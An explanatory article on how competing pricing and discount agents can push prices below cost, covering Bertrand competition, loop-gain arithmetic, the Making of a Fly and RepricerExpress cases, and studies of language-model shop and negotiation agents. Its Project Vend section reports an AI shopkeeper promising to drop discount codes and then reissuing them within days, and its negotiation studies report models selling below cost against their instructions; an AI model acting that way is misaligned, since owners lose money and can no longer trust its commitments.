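# How interacting pricing and discount agents can drive prices and margins toward zero

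## Pricing agents, discount agents and what counts as a race to the bottom

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's list price. A discount agent is software that decides which buyers get a coupon, promotion or negotiated reduction, and how large the discount is. When competing sellers' agents react to one another, one price cut can trigger the next, and prices can keep falling even though every agent is doing what its owner asked. A race to the bottom is a self-reinforcing fall that pushes what buyers pay below the sellers' costs. Some pricing agents have the opposite effect and keep prices well above the competitive level.

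Amazon gives its professional sellers a pricing agent at no extra charge. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, the seller picks a reference price, such as the lowest price offered for the same product, and chooses whether to price below, at or above it. The seller also sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum. The tool then changes the price automatically, usually in less than 15 minutes.

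The online marketplace Etsy offers sellers a discount agent. If a seller turns it on, a shopper who leaves an item in the cart for more than two hours gets an email offering a discount on it, at most once every two days, according to Etsy's *How to Set Up Sales and Discounts for Your Shop*. The list price doesn't change for other shoppers. Other discount agents use far more data than the contents of a cart. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that retailers can track even a shopper's mouse movements and use them to tailor prices, and that the intermediaries the staff examined worked with at least 250 clients.

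Developers build such agents in three ways. The simplest is a set of fixed rules, and a pricing agent of this kind that reacts to competitors' prices is called a repricer. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental repricer modelled on commercial ones. It consists of only a starting price, a rule for when the seller has the winning offer, a rule for when it does not, and an instruction for when the calculated price passes an upper or lower limit. The seller's costs are not an input, so in a tool like this they affect prices only if the seller considers them when choosing the settings.

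A learning algorithm starts without a rule about rivals. It tries different prices, records what each one earns and shifts toward those that earn more. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, in Quanta Magazine, notes that many of these programs are much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI. With a language model, the seller states the goal in plain language in a prompt, and the model reads past prices and results and responds with a new price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mentions that vendors already supply blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's pricing and campaign systems and prepare price or promotion changes for a person to approve. One such agent could handle both pricing and discounts.

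In a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 UK firms over the three months to January 2026, 21% used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026, *This time it's personal*). Fixed rules remain far more common in e-commerce than learning algorithms, according to Hillenbrand and colleagues. Agents that act with some independence are rarer still. In a November 2025 survey behind McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing*, generally fewer than 10% of respondents used them for any given pricing task in sales between businesses. The Kansas City Fed found that the share of US pricing jobs that call for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and that larger firms were much more likely to adopt AI for pricing. The job figures measure hiring, so they are weak evidence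 of how many prices machines now set.

### Unit cost, break-even price and margin

All the arithmetic here uses an example from a Macmillan microeconomics textbook. A Walmart and a Target stand next to each other and sell the same games console. Each additional console costs either store $150, which covers the wholesale price and the work of stocking and selling it. This is the unit cost, which economists call marginal cost. The textbook leaves out fixed costs, which stay the same however much a store sells, so we will assume that each store also pays $5,000 a month for rent, salaries and software.

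If a store sells 500 consoles a month, its fixed costs come to $10 per console and its break-even price is $160. Suppose its pricing agent lists the console at $175 and its discount agent gives every buyer $10 off. The net price, which is what the buyer pays, is $165. The margin is the net price minus the $150 unit cost, which comes to $15, or about 9% of the net price. Over the month the store earns $7,500 above its unit costs, pays $5,000 in fixed costs and keeps $2,500. With the same sales and no coupon, it would have kept $7,500, so a discount of less than 6% removed two thirds of its profit.

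The break-even price also falls as sales rise, from $170 at 250 consoles a month to $155 at 1,000, so a price cut can look sound to the seller who makes it. If a net price of $165 drew every customer away from the store next door, the seller would clear $10,000 a month instead of $7,500, as long as that store didn't respond.

### Bertrand competition

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered what happens when the store next door does respond. In the model named after him, two sellers offer an identical good at the same unit cost, and each can supply the whole market. Buyers take the cheaper offer and split evenly if the prices are equal.

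If both stores charge $175 and split 1,000 buyers evenly, each sells 500 consoles at a margin of $25 and earns $12,500, ignoring fixed costs. If Target cuts its price by one cent to $174.99, it sells all 1,000 and earns $24,990, while Walmart earns nothing. Economists call the price that earns a seller the most, given what the other seller charges, its best response. Target's best response to $175 is $174.99, Walmart's best response to that is $174.98, and the same reasoning applies at every price below.

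Undercutting stops at $150, which is unit cost. A store that charged less would win every buyer but lose money on each sale, and one that charged more would sell nothing. When both charge $150, neither can do better by changing its own price. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is a best response to the others'. If prices come in whole cents, both stores charging one cent above unit cost is also an equilibrium, because selling to half the buyers at a one-cent margin is better than selling to all of them at no margin (Boyd, 2022, *Intermediate Microeconomics*). The competitive price is the price sellers reach when each responds best to the others in a single round. For identical goods, it is at or just above unit cost.

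In the textbook model, the stores set their prices at the same time, and the long series of undercuts happens only in their reasoning. Two repricers make those cuts publicly, in their posted prices. If they took turns, with one cut every 15 minutes, going from $175 to $150 would take 26 days in one-cent steps (2,500 cuts) and about six hours in one-dollar steps.

Learning algorithms mostly bring prices close to unit cost too, but slowly. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard algorithms, including each with a copy of itself, in a market with Bertrand's rules. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled close to unit cost. Pairs that made full use of the rival's price settled there within 10,000 rounds. Where neither algorithm did so, the median was 600,000 rounds, or 17 years at one round every 15 minutes. A sudden price collapse in a live shop is therefore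 unlikely to come from a learning algorithm that starts from scratch, and much more likely to come from a crude rule.

The crude rule, "stay one cent below the cheapest rival," matches the best response down to $150, which is what a console costs the stores. Stores that know their cost stop there, whereas the crude rule goes on to $149.99. Bertrand's argument explains a fall to unit cost, but a fall below it must have another cause, such as a rule without a proper lower limit or a discount that nobody has counted.

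Real markets rarely fit the model exactly. When buyers see some difference between the goods, a seller who charges a little more keeps some of its customers, so sellers have less reason to undercut each other. In an example from Boyd, two similar products each cost $10 to supply, and the equilibrium prices are $54 and $48. Online marketplaces come closer to Bertrand's conditions because many sellers list the same item on one page, but sellers there still compete on more than price. Amazon tells sellers that a lower price can help them win the Featured Offer, the most visible spot, but that stock, delivery and customer service also count.

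### Four places where a fall can end

At $150, each store's margin is zero, so each loses its $5,000 in fixed costs every month and neither can stay in business. This is partly why economists call Bertrand's result a paradox. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014), nearly every firm has some fixed costs, and firms entering this type of two-seller market could never cover them.

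People who talk of prices "collapsing" or "going to zero" may therefore mean quite different things. For a store that sells 500 consoles a month, the four usual meanings look like this:

| Where the fall ends | Example net price | Margin per console | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above unit cost, below break-even | $155 | $5 | −$2,500 |
| Near unit cost | $150 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Below unit cost | $140 | −$10 | −$10,000 |
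| Near zero | $1 | −$149 | −$79,500 |

At $155 the store loses money but should stay open for now, because each console sold pays $5 toward rent that is due anyway. OpenStax's *How Perfectly Competitive Firms Make Output Decisions* gives a similar example of a yoga centre that owes $10,000 a month in rent and would pay teachers $15,000. If classes bring in $20,000, the centre loses $5,000 by opening and $10,000 by closing, so it opens, at least until the lease runs out. A price in this range can therefore last for months, with sales that look healthy and a positive margin on each one, while the business is failing.

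At $140, however, each sale adds $10 to the loss, and an owner who noticed would stop selling. An agent with no cost figure among its inputs will keep selling and increase the month's loss.

A net price near zero is different from a margin near zero. For a console, it would mean a serious error in the software or its configuration. But an extra copy of a downloadable game costs its seller almost nothing, so ordinary Bertrand competition can bring the price close to zero. A claim that agents drive prices "toward zero" may refer to the price or the margin, and it's worth checking which. In theory, competition drives margins toward zero for all identical goods, but prices only for those that cost almost nothing to supply.

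Under the definition at the start, all four rows can be the outcome of a race to the bottom, since all four prices are below the store's break-even price of $160. But the price cuts must also lead to further cuts. A shop that deliberately clears out last year's model at $140 is selling below unit cost, but a single planned markdown is not a race to the bottom.

### When a falling price does harm

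One objection to calling this a problem is that competition is supposed to lower prices. If two repricers take the console from $175 to $160, a thousand buyers a month save a total of $15,000 that the stores used to keep. The FTC takes roughly this view in its guidance for businesses, saying that prices can be too low, "but not very often". Selling below cost may just reflect vigorous competition, and a seller who can't match a rival's price may be facing a more efficient rival.

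The objection is right for most price drops, even some that close a store. If Target could supply consoles for $140 and Walmart for no less than $150, a price that drove Walmart out would move buyers to the cheaper supplier, which is not a market failure.

The two stores in the example have identical costs, however, and at $150 both are losing $5,000 a month. Which one closes first depends on which has more cash, not on which is more efficient. Both may close, as language-model firms did in a simulated market. Buyers then lose a supplier that could have served them indefinitely at $160, a price they had been willing to pay.

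Sellers can cut quality before they go out of business. A store stuck selling at $155 can get back to break-even by cutting the cost of each sale by $5, through thinner packaging, slower delivery or ignoring return requests. Buyers see the lower price at once but discover the lower quality later. Bertrand's model doesn't account for this because it holds the product fixed.

The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* describes how buyers may gain at first from prices below cost but end up worse off once competitors have left and the remaining firm charges more than it could before. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why new competitors stay away: a firm that has already paid its fixed costs can drop its price to unit cost whenever a newcomer appears, while the newcomer still has those costs to recover. A surviving seller that leaves its repricer running poses this threat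 without planning to. The FTC considers the whole sequence rare, and doubts that one company could price below cost long enough to drive out its rivals in a market with many sellers, such as petrol retailing. The danger is greater where only two or three sellers offer the same product and starting a business is expensive.

A document that Lina Khan made public in *Statement Regarding Request for Public Comment Predatory Pricing* defines predatory pricing as selling below cost to undermine rivals, with a dangerous probability of recovering the losses after they have gone. It warns that this can be extremely difficult to prove. Under the FTC's guidance, pricing below one's own costs is not a violation unless it is part of a strategy to eliminate competitors. Two repricers that undercut each other by a cent at a time are not carrying out such a strategy, and their owners very likely have none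 either. Antitrust law will therefore probably do little for a seller being ruined by the falling prices, even if buyers are left with a single seller, as they would be after successful predatory pricing.

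## How two sensible pricing rules form a loop

The repricers in the console example undercut each other by a cent at a time, but many sellers choose a percentage instead. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, most repricing tools follow simple rules, such as pricing a fixed amount or a percentage above or below the closest competitors. If one seller uses a seemingly harmless rule like "2% below the cheapest rival" and the rival's software also uses a percentage rule, the two percentages multiply.

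### Loop gain

Suppose sellers A and B offer the same item. A's repricer charges *a* times B's price, and B's repricer charges *b* times A's price. Each of these is a reaction rule, which sets an agent's price based on what the agent observes, here the rival's price. If B starts at price P, A moves to *a*P and B then moves to *ab*P. Each round multiplies B's price by *ab*, called the loop gain, so after *n* rounds B's price is P × (*ab*)ⁿ.

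The price decays toward zero if the loop gain is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the price returns to its starting value after every round, whatever that value is. The formula doesn't include costs or buyers, so neither can stop the price from rising or falling.

Suppose A charges 2% less than B (*a* = 0.98) and B charges 1% less than A (*b* = 0.99). The item costs either seller $12, and B starts at $20. The loop gain is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the price falls by about 3% each round. A round of 15 minutes is realistic because the repricing tool BQool could change each listing that often, according to ChannelX, a news site for online sellers.

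| Round | Time since the start | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | $19.60 | $19.40 |
| 5 | 1 h 15 min | $17.37 | $17.19 |
| 10 | 2 h 30 min | $14.93 | $14.78 |
| 16 | 4 h | $12.45 | $12.33 |
| 17 | 4 h 15 min | $12.08 | $11.96 |
| 50 | 12 h 30 min | $4.45 | $4.41 |

B's price drops below unit cost in round 17, a little over four hours after the start. The formula gives the same answer, since log(12/20) ÷ log(0.9702) is 16.9, which rounds up to 17. If fixed costs put the break-even price at $15, both sellers have been below it since round 10. In theory the price never quite reaches zero, but if the software rounds to the nearest cent, the price would stop falling at about 25 cents, where 2% is only half a cent.

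Neither seller can tell from their own rule alone whether prices will rise or fall. With A's rule unchanged, prices fall if the rival charges 1% more than A (0.98 × 1.01 = 0.9898) and rise if the rival charges 3% more (0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094).

The borderline case is common, because two sellers who match each other's prices have a loop gain of exactly 1. Their price stays steady until something changes it, but then it doesn't return to its earlier level. If A's owner switches the repricer off and runs a one-day sale at $13, B matches it. When A's repricer comes back on, it matches B, and both prices stay at $13 after the sale ends.

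Two agents that undercut each other by one cent also form a loop. Each round lowers the price by two cents, so going from $20 to $12 takes 400 rounds, or just over four days. The repricing company RepricerExpress recommends that new users start with templates such as "Beat by 1p/1c" or "Match". If all sellers use such templates, prices can still fall a long way, but a person has days to notice, compared with hours under the percentage rules.

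### What an anchor does

An anchor is a part of the rule that doesn't depend on the rival. Suppose each seller charges the average of an $18 target and the price its old rule would give. A then charges $9 plus 0.49 times B's price, and B charges $9 plus 0.495 times A's price. From the same $20 start, B's price goes to $18.31, then $17.90, then $17.80. A's price settles at $17.70 and B's at $17.76, and both are within two cents of those values after four rounds.

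The loop gain is now 0.49 × 0.495, or about 0.24, much lower than before. The price still doesn't collapse, because the loop gain now multiplies only the price's distance from its resting point. If A's rule is "*c* plus *a* times B's price" and B's is "*d* plus *b* times A's price", with *ab* below 1, A's price settles at (*c* + *ad*) ÷ (1 − *ab*). When *c* and *d* are both zero, the resting point is zero, which is why prices never stopped falling under the first pair of rules.

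With two sellers, one anchored rule is enough to keep prices from falling toward zero. In INSEAD Knowledge, Dana Popescu, who teaches at the business school INSEAD, describes two rules that work well together. The seller with the worse customer ratings charges a percentage less than the competitor, while the better-rated seller adds a percentage of the competitor's price to the lowest price it would accept. If the better-rated seller, A, charges $12 plus 30% of B's price and B stays 1% below A, the prices settle at $17.07 for A and $16.90 for B. A has to accept charging more than B, which is easier for a seller with better ratings.

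A badly chosen anchor can leave the price somewhere neither seller wants. With only 2% of the weight on the $18 target instead of half, the example settles at about $10.35, well below the $12 unit cost. Prices can also settle too high. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) surveyed 185 repricing tools in *Pricing algorithms out of the box* and show a rule from one of them, Prisync, that charges €5 more than the cheapest competitor, as long as the price is at least €5 above cost. If a seller uses that rule against a single rival who charges 2% less, that seller's price settles at €250, whatever the product is. With a round every 15 minutes, an item that started at €20 would cost more than €200 within a day.

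### Delay, a third seller and a price floor

The length of a round varies a lot between tools. RepricerExpress' *How Amazon repricing works and how long it takes* (2015) gives 5 to 15 minutes between uploads to Amazon and says other tools may take up to an hour. Repricer's *How Amazon Repricing Works* gives two minutes. At that rate, the 17 rounds of the falling example would take 34 minutes. If one of the sellers updates only once a day, the same fall takes 17 days. Delay changes the speed of the loop but not its gain or resting point.

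Timing matters more when someone corrects a price by hand, although the correction never changes the loop gain. Suppose A's owner notices the problem after round 17 and enters $20 while B is still at $11.96. If A's repricer runs next, it undoes the correction by setting A's price to $11.72. If B's repricer runs first, it raises B's price to $19.80, and the whole decline starts again.

If a third seller, C, undercuts its cheapest rival by 1%, it adds a third factor to the loop gain, which drops to 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605. Prices then fall below unit cost in round 13 instead of 17. An anchored third seller doesn't help much and may not stop the fall, although one anchored seller is enough to protect a market with two sellers. Once A and B are both cheaper than C, each follows only the other, and C's rule no longer affects either price.

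A person can also manipulate the loop from outside. A reader's comment under a report by Tamebay (2014), now ChannelX, describes a merchant who told a radio show about doing this with about 1,000 products. The merchant cut prices so that rivals' repricers would follow, waited until the rivals had sold out at a thin margin, and then raised prices again. The story is second-hand, but the tactic works against any rule that follows the cheapest offer.

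A price floor is the lowest price an agent may set, and most repricers have a setting for one. Suppose A's floor is $14 and B's is $13. The fall continues until A reaches $14. B then charges 1% less, $13.86, and stays there. The higher floor ends the fall, and the seller with the lower floor gets the sales. In *Automated Pricing Tool*, on Amazon's seller forum, Seller_4MlYJvoHfdkDh asked whether two sellers who each undercut by 1p would keep lowering their prices every 15 minutes, and called it "a very daft system". Another seller confirmed that they would, and added that the repricing stops when either seller reaches their minimum.

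A floor can therefore easily become the actual price. If both sellers set it at their $12 unit cost, both end up at $12 with nothing left for fixed costs, and any coupon applied afterwards takes them below cost. What the software does at the floor also matters. The experimental repricer that Hillenbrand and colleagues built offers three choices: go to the minimum, stay at the current price or jump to the maximum. Jumping to the maximum can start a price cycle, in which the undercutting begins again from a high price.

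### *The Making of a Fly*

The best-documented case of such a loop raised prices. In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how the prices kept rising over the following days and a pattern emerged.

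Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so both prices rose about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days.

Two fixed multipliers are enough to explain the whole rise in Eisen's figures. On the second day of watching, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this loop gain would bring it to $23.70 million, and the peak Eisen recorded on April 18 was $23,698,655.93.

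Both rules had a plausible purpose. Profnath apparently wanted to slightly undercut every other seller of new copies. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, planning to buy a copy from someone else after the sale. It would therefore have needed to charge well above its competitor's price. But because profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any bordeebook markup of more than 0.17% over profnath's price would make both prices climb.

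On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported that the price was back up to $237.19 by April 23. Someone had evidently corrected the price but left at least part of the loop running. If the original climb also began near $135, it took about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or seven weeks at one round a day.

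A rising loop is fairly harmless to the sellers. Nobody buys a $23 million book, so they lose at most a sale. A falling loop brings in orders, and more of them the further the price drops below cost. A seller who watches only sales will mistake this for success until the stock is gone.

### The RepricerExpress incident

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, 2014, thousands of items on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as 1p. The sellers all used the pricing software RepricerExpress. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* reports that Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of the problem when a competitor phoned, and had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. A customer of another shop ordered 59 mobile phones at 1p each.

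Amazon cancelled most of the orders. The lasting losses came largely from goods that sellers kept in Amazon's warehouses, where staff could pack and ship an order before the seller had seen it. The video games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy dress company, told The Guardian that the night would probably cost £15,000 to £20,000. Le Corre said that more than £30,000 worth of orders was already marked as dispatched.

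Reports differ on the cause. Fortune describes "a self-reinforcing loop" in which the software repriced goods down to a penny, but gives no source. INSEAD Knowledge similarly describes a rule to price slightly below competitors that ran without human control until prices hit bottom. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* instead describes a software failure, saying that RepricerExpress was never supposed to go below the seller's minimum price but "somehow, this safeguard was ignored".

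The company's statements fit the second account better. Tamebay quoted its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, as describing a problem that "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon". He didn't mention competitors' prices or a price war. In an email to clients that evening, the company called it "an issue with our software". But Doherty also said the company was still investigating, and two days after the incident it had not told clients the cause.

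The timing is stronger evidence. With uploads every 5 to 15 minutes, the interval that RepricerExpress gave three months later, there could be at most 12 rounds in an hour. In 12 rounds, two sellers who undercut each other by 1p would lower a price by 24p. The percentage rules from the $20 example would take a £12.99 board game to £9.04. Reaching 1p would have required a cut of about 45% in every round, which is more than any sensible undercutting rule would make.

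The range of goods also points to a fault. Shoppers found mattresses, headphones, batteries and clothing at 1p within the same hour. For a loop to do this, each product would have needed its own aggressive rivals, all reaching 1p at about the same time. A single fault could easily do it in a system that could reprice 60,000 listings an hour, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. An earlier glitch at a repricing service, in 2012, also produced one-penny listings and reportedly affected 100 merchants, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*.

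Sellers' individual settings may have played some part. One buyer got 95 board games for 99p each rather than 1p, and a seller who commented under the Tamebay report said that only part of their stock was affected, mainly on Amazon's German site. But a software fault that bypassed the minimum prices is a much more likely cause, so the incident is poor evidence that competing repricers can drive prices to a penny within an hour.

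The minimum prices that failed were set in the repricer. Amazon had its own check for suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of it. EcommerceBytes reported that, the week before the failure, Amazon UK had told merchants this blanket opt-out would end on January 14, 2015. From then on, they would have to give Amazon a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would deactivate any listing whose price looked like an error.

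## How a pricing agent and a discount agent undo each other's limits

A minimum price in a repricer limits only the list price. If other software issues coupons, buyers can pay less than the minimum even though the repricer works correctly. This can happen just by buying a repricer from one company and a coupon tool from another.

### Matching a rival's discounted price

In a constructed example, firms A and B sell the same product. Each firm's pricing agent sets its list price equal to the rival's net price, and each firm's discount agent then gives every buyer 10% off.

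A's list price starts at $100, and its discount agent takes off 10%, so its buyers pay $90. B's pricing agent matches the $90, B's discount agent takes off 10%, and B's buyers pay $81. A then matches the $81 and discounts again. As this repeats, the net prices are $90, $81, $72.90, $65.61, $59.05, $53.14 and $47.83. If the product costs each firm $50, the seventh net price is the first below cost. With one price change every 15 minutes, that happens an hour and a half after the first sale price of $90.

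The discounts lower the loop gain from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though neither pricing agent undercuts anyone.

Each pricing agent wrongly compares its own list price with its rival's discounted price. For its buyers to pay $90 after 10% off, B has to list at $90 ÷ 0.9 = $100. If both agents set list prices this way, both firms stay at $100, their buyers pay $90, and the loop ends. Comparing list prices with list prices would also stop the fall, but then neither firm would react if its rival offered larger coupons.

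Padding works only while the pricing agent bases it on the current discount. If both discount agents move to 15% and the padding is still set for 10%, each step multiplies the net price by 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.944, and prices start falling again. If they cut the discount to 5%, the factor is about 1.056 and prices rise.

The loop also requires each agent to see what the rival's buyers pay. A public coupon or sale banner shows this, but a discount emailed to one shopper doesn't. Private discounts therefore protect firms from this loop, though not from the next one, because a firm can always see its own sales.

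### A loop inside one firm

Suppose, again as a constructed example, that a firm has no rivals. Once a week its pricing agent sets the list price to the average amount buyers paid the week before, as an estimate of what the product is worth to them. The discount agent gives everyone 10% off. In the first week the list price is $100 and buyers pay $90. In the second week the list price is $90 and they pay $81. Over seven weeks, the firm charges the same seven net prices as before.

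A fall like this would be hard to miss, but it is harder to spot when the discount agent is more selective. If 30% of buyers get the 10% discount, the average payment is 97% of the list price, so the list price falls by 3% a week and is below $50 after 23 weeks. The owner could easily mistake this decline for weak demand.

The pricing agent can use padding here too, returning the list price to $100 every week by dividing the average payment by 0.97, or by 0.9 when everyone gets the discount.

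The underlying mistake is to treat the discounted price as the most the buyer would have paid. A sale at $90 shows only that the buyer was willing to pay at least $90. If the sales records contained the list price instead, the pricing agent would make the opposite error. It would treat sales made at $90 as if they had been made at $100, and would tend to keep the list price too high.

### Limits that don't add up

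An owner worried about such loops will probably give each agent a limit. In another constructed example, a product has a unit cost of $50. The pricing agent may never list it below $60 (120% of cost), and the discount agent may never give more than 15% off. The lowest possible price seems to be $60 × 0.85 = $51, a dollar above cost.

Then a buyer who already has a 15% cart coupon adds a 15% welcome code at checkout. The price drops from $51 to $43.35, and the firm loses $6.65 on the sale. No agent broke its rule, since the list price was $60 and neither discount exceeded 15%.

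| 15% codes used | Net price from a $60 list price | Margin | Lowest list price that covers the $50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $51.00 | $1.00 | $58.83 |
| 2 | $43.35 | −$6.65 | $69.21 |
| 3 | $36.85 | −$13.15 | $81.42 |

The 120% limit is enough for one discount code, but two codes would need a limit of about 138%. Setting the limit correctly therefore requires knowing how many codes the checkout accepts, which may be a setting in someone else's software. A floor on the net price would avoid this problem because it applies after the last code.

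If the list price were usually $100, a buyer with two 15% codes would still pay $72.25, and nobody would notice the gap. But a price loop can push the list price down to its limit and keep it there. If firms A and B both had the $60 limit, they would reach it after five price changes, and buyers with a single 10% discount would pay $54. From then on, the firm would lose money on every buyer with two 15% codes.

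### Why both agents' results look good

Meanwhile, the owner sees encouraging reports. If the owner judges the pricing agent by competitiveness, meaning how often its list price is no higher than what the rival's buyers pay, the agent gets a perfect score after every update. If the owner judges the discount agent by conversion, the share of visitors who buy, its score rises as the net price falls.

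Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that 30 of every 1,000 visitors buy when the price is $90 and 70 buy when it is $47.83. The lower price raises conversion from 3% to 7% and revenue from $2,700 to $3,348. After unit costs, a gain of $1,200 becomes a loss of $152, but neither agent's measure includes the unit cost.

A discount agent that ignores costs can still raise profit if something else limits its discounts. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) describe a coupon algorithm they built for a large US home decor retailer, which emails each customer a daily coupon for 10% to 20% off. The algorithm maximised the next day's expected revenue and ignored what the goods cost. In an 11-day test on 20 million customers, it raised profit by 5.6% and revenue by 4.5% compared with the retailer's older method. It gave small coupons to people who were likely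 to buy anyway and large ones to people who needed an incentive. An employee also adjusted it every day to keep the total value of the discounts within a budget, a limit that neither agent in the constructed examples has.

### Project Vend

None of the studies discussed here documents a company whose prices collapsed because separate pricing and discount agents worked against each other. In the closest real case, one agent controlled both prices and discounts, and the pressure came from customers asking for deals rather than from a competitor.

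In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging platform Slack. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

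Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other customers used those codes to lower the prices it had already quoted them. Claudius gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers, which made the discount effectively a 25% price cut. Claudius agreed that the employee had an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but offered them again within days.

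For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In one message to Claudius, Cash required its own approval for all financial decisions and ruled out any margin under 50%.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), says that after Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 10% discount on a $20 item costs a shop $2, whereas a full refund costs it $20. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. As with the two coupon codes, limiting one way of reducing the price did little to limit the others.

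The shop started to make money, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic suspects that this may have happened in spite of Cash, the supervising agent, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. It gives more credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check a price with its research tools before quoting it, which tended to raise its quotes. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. So much changed in the same period that it's hard to say how much any one change contributed, but the case that Cash helped is the weakest.

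### Agents that negotiate with other agents

Claudius's customers were people, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested what happens when the buyer is a language model too. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself. They bargained over 50 products from a set of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and the seller was told to reject any deal below it.

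Each pair bargained over each product at five buyer budgets, ranging from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. At the lowest budget, there was no deal that both sides could properly accept, so the right outcome was to walk away.

Every model sometimes sold below cost anyway. The rate ranged from 0.31% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and five of the nine models stayed below 1%. Most models sold below cost more often when the buyer had the lowest budget, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate then reached almost 18.5%. That was the only budget at which o4-mini sold below cost. All nine models are old, and the stronger ones made far fewer such sales, so current models may well do better. Still, an instruction in a prompt isn't a dependable price floor, especially when a buyer insists on a very low price.

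Ranking the study's sellers by conversion, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, would have put some of the worst earners near the top. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed more deals than most of the others, but on thin margins. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

As a buyer, the strong model DeepSeek-R1 paid 14.13% less to GPT-3.5 than to a copy of itself. This figure compares what buyers paid, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) both describe it as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit must be larger, because the weaker seller's costs didn't fall with its prices. For a seller with a 20% margin, a price cut of 14.13% would remove about 70% of the profit per sale.

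Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trace this behaviour to training. Developers train general-purpose models on human feedback, which tends to reward politeness and cooperation, and the resulting models close many deals but earn less on each. In the paper's simulated market, one seller talks privately to several buyers and has a limited number of messages. Standard models tended to fixate on the highest early bid instead of finding out who could pay more. The researchers then trained a seller whose reward depended on the gap between price and cost, with a penalty for any offer below cost. It earned substantially more than leading general models, which suggests that the problem comes from what developers reward and is not inherent in language models.

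Owners may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, and the company ran the same market several times with different models. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The goods were second-hand and had no wholesale cost, so the experiment can't show how often such agents sell at a loss.

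### What a deep discount does to later sales

A discount can also reduce what a seller earns later, because buyers get used to it. As part of the test at the home decor retailer, 150,000 customers received a random coupon of 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% every day for 11 days. Baek and colleagues found that customers who had recently seen a large discount were generally less likely to buy. Among customers with a small coupon (12% or 15%) on a given day, the purchase rate was 7.1% higher for those who had seen only small coupons over the previous three days.

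With a seven-day memory, the difference was 137.1%, but this figure deserves little weight because it probably rests on a dozen purchases or fewer. Only one customer in 128 would get seven small coupons in a row by chance, and fewer than one in 1,000 daily observations ended in a purchase.

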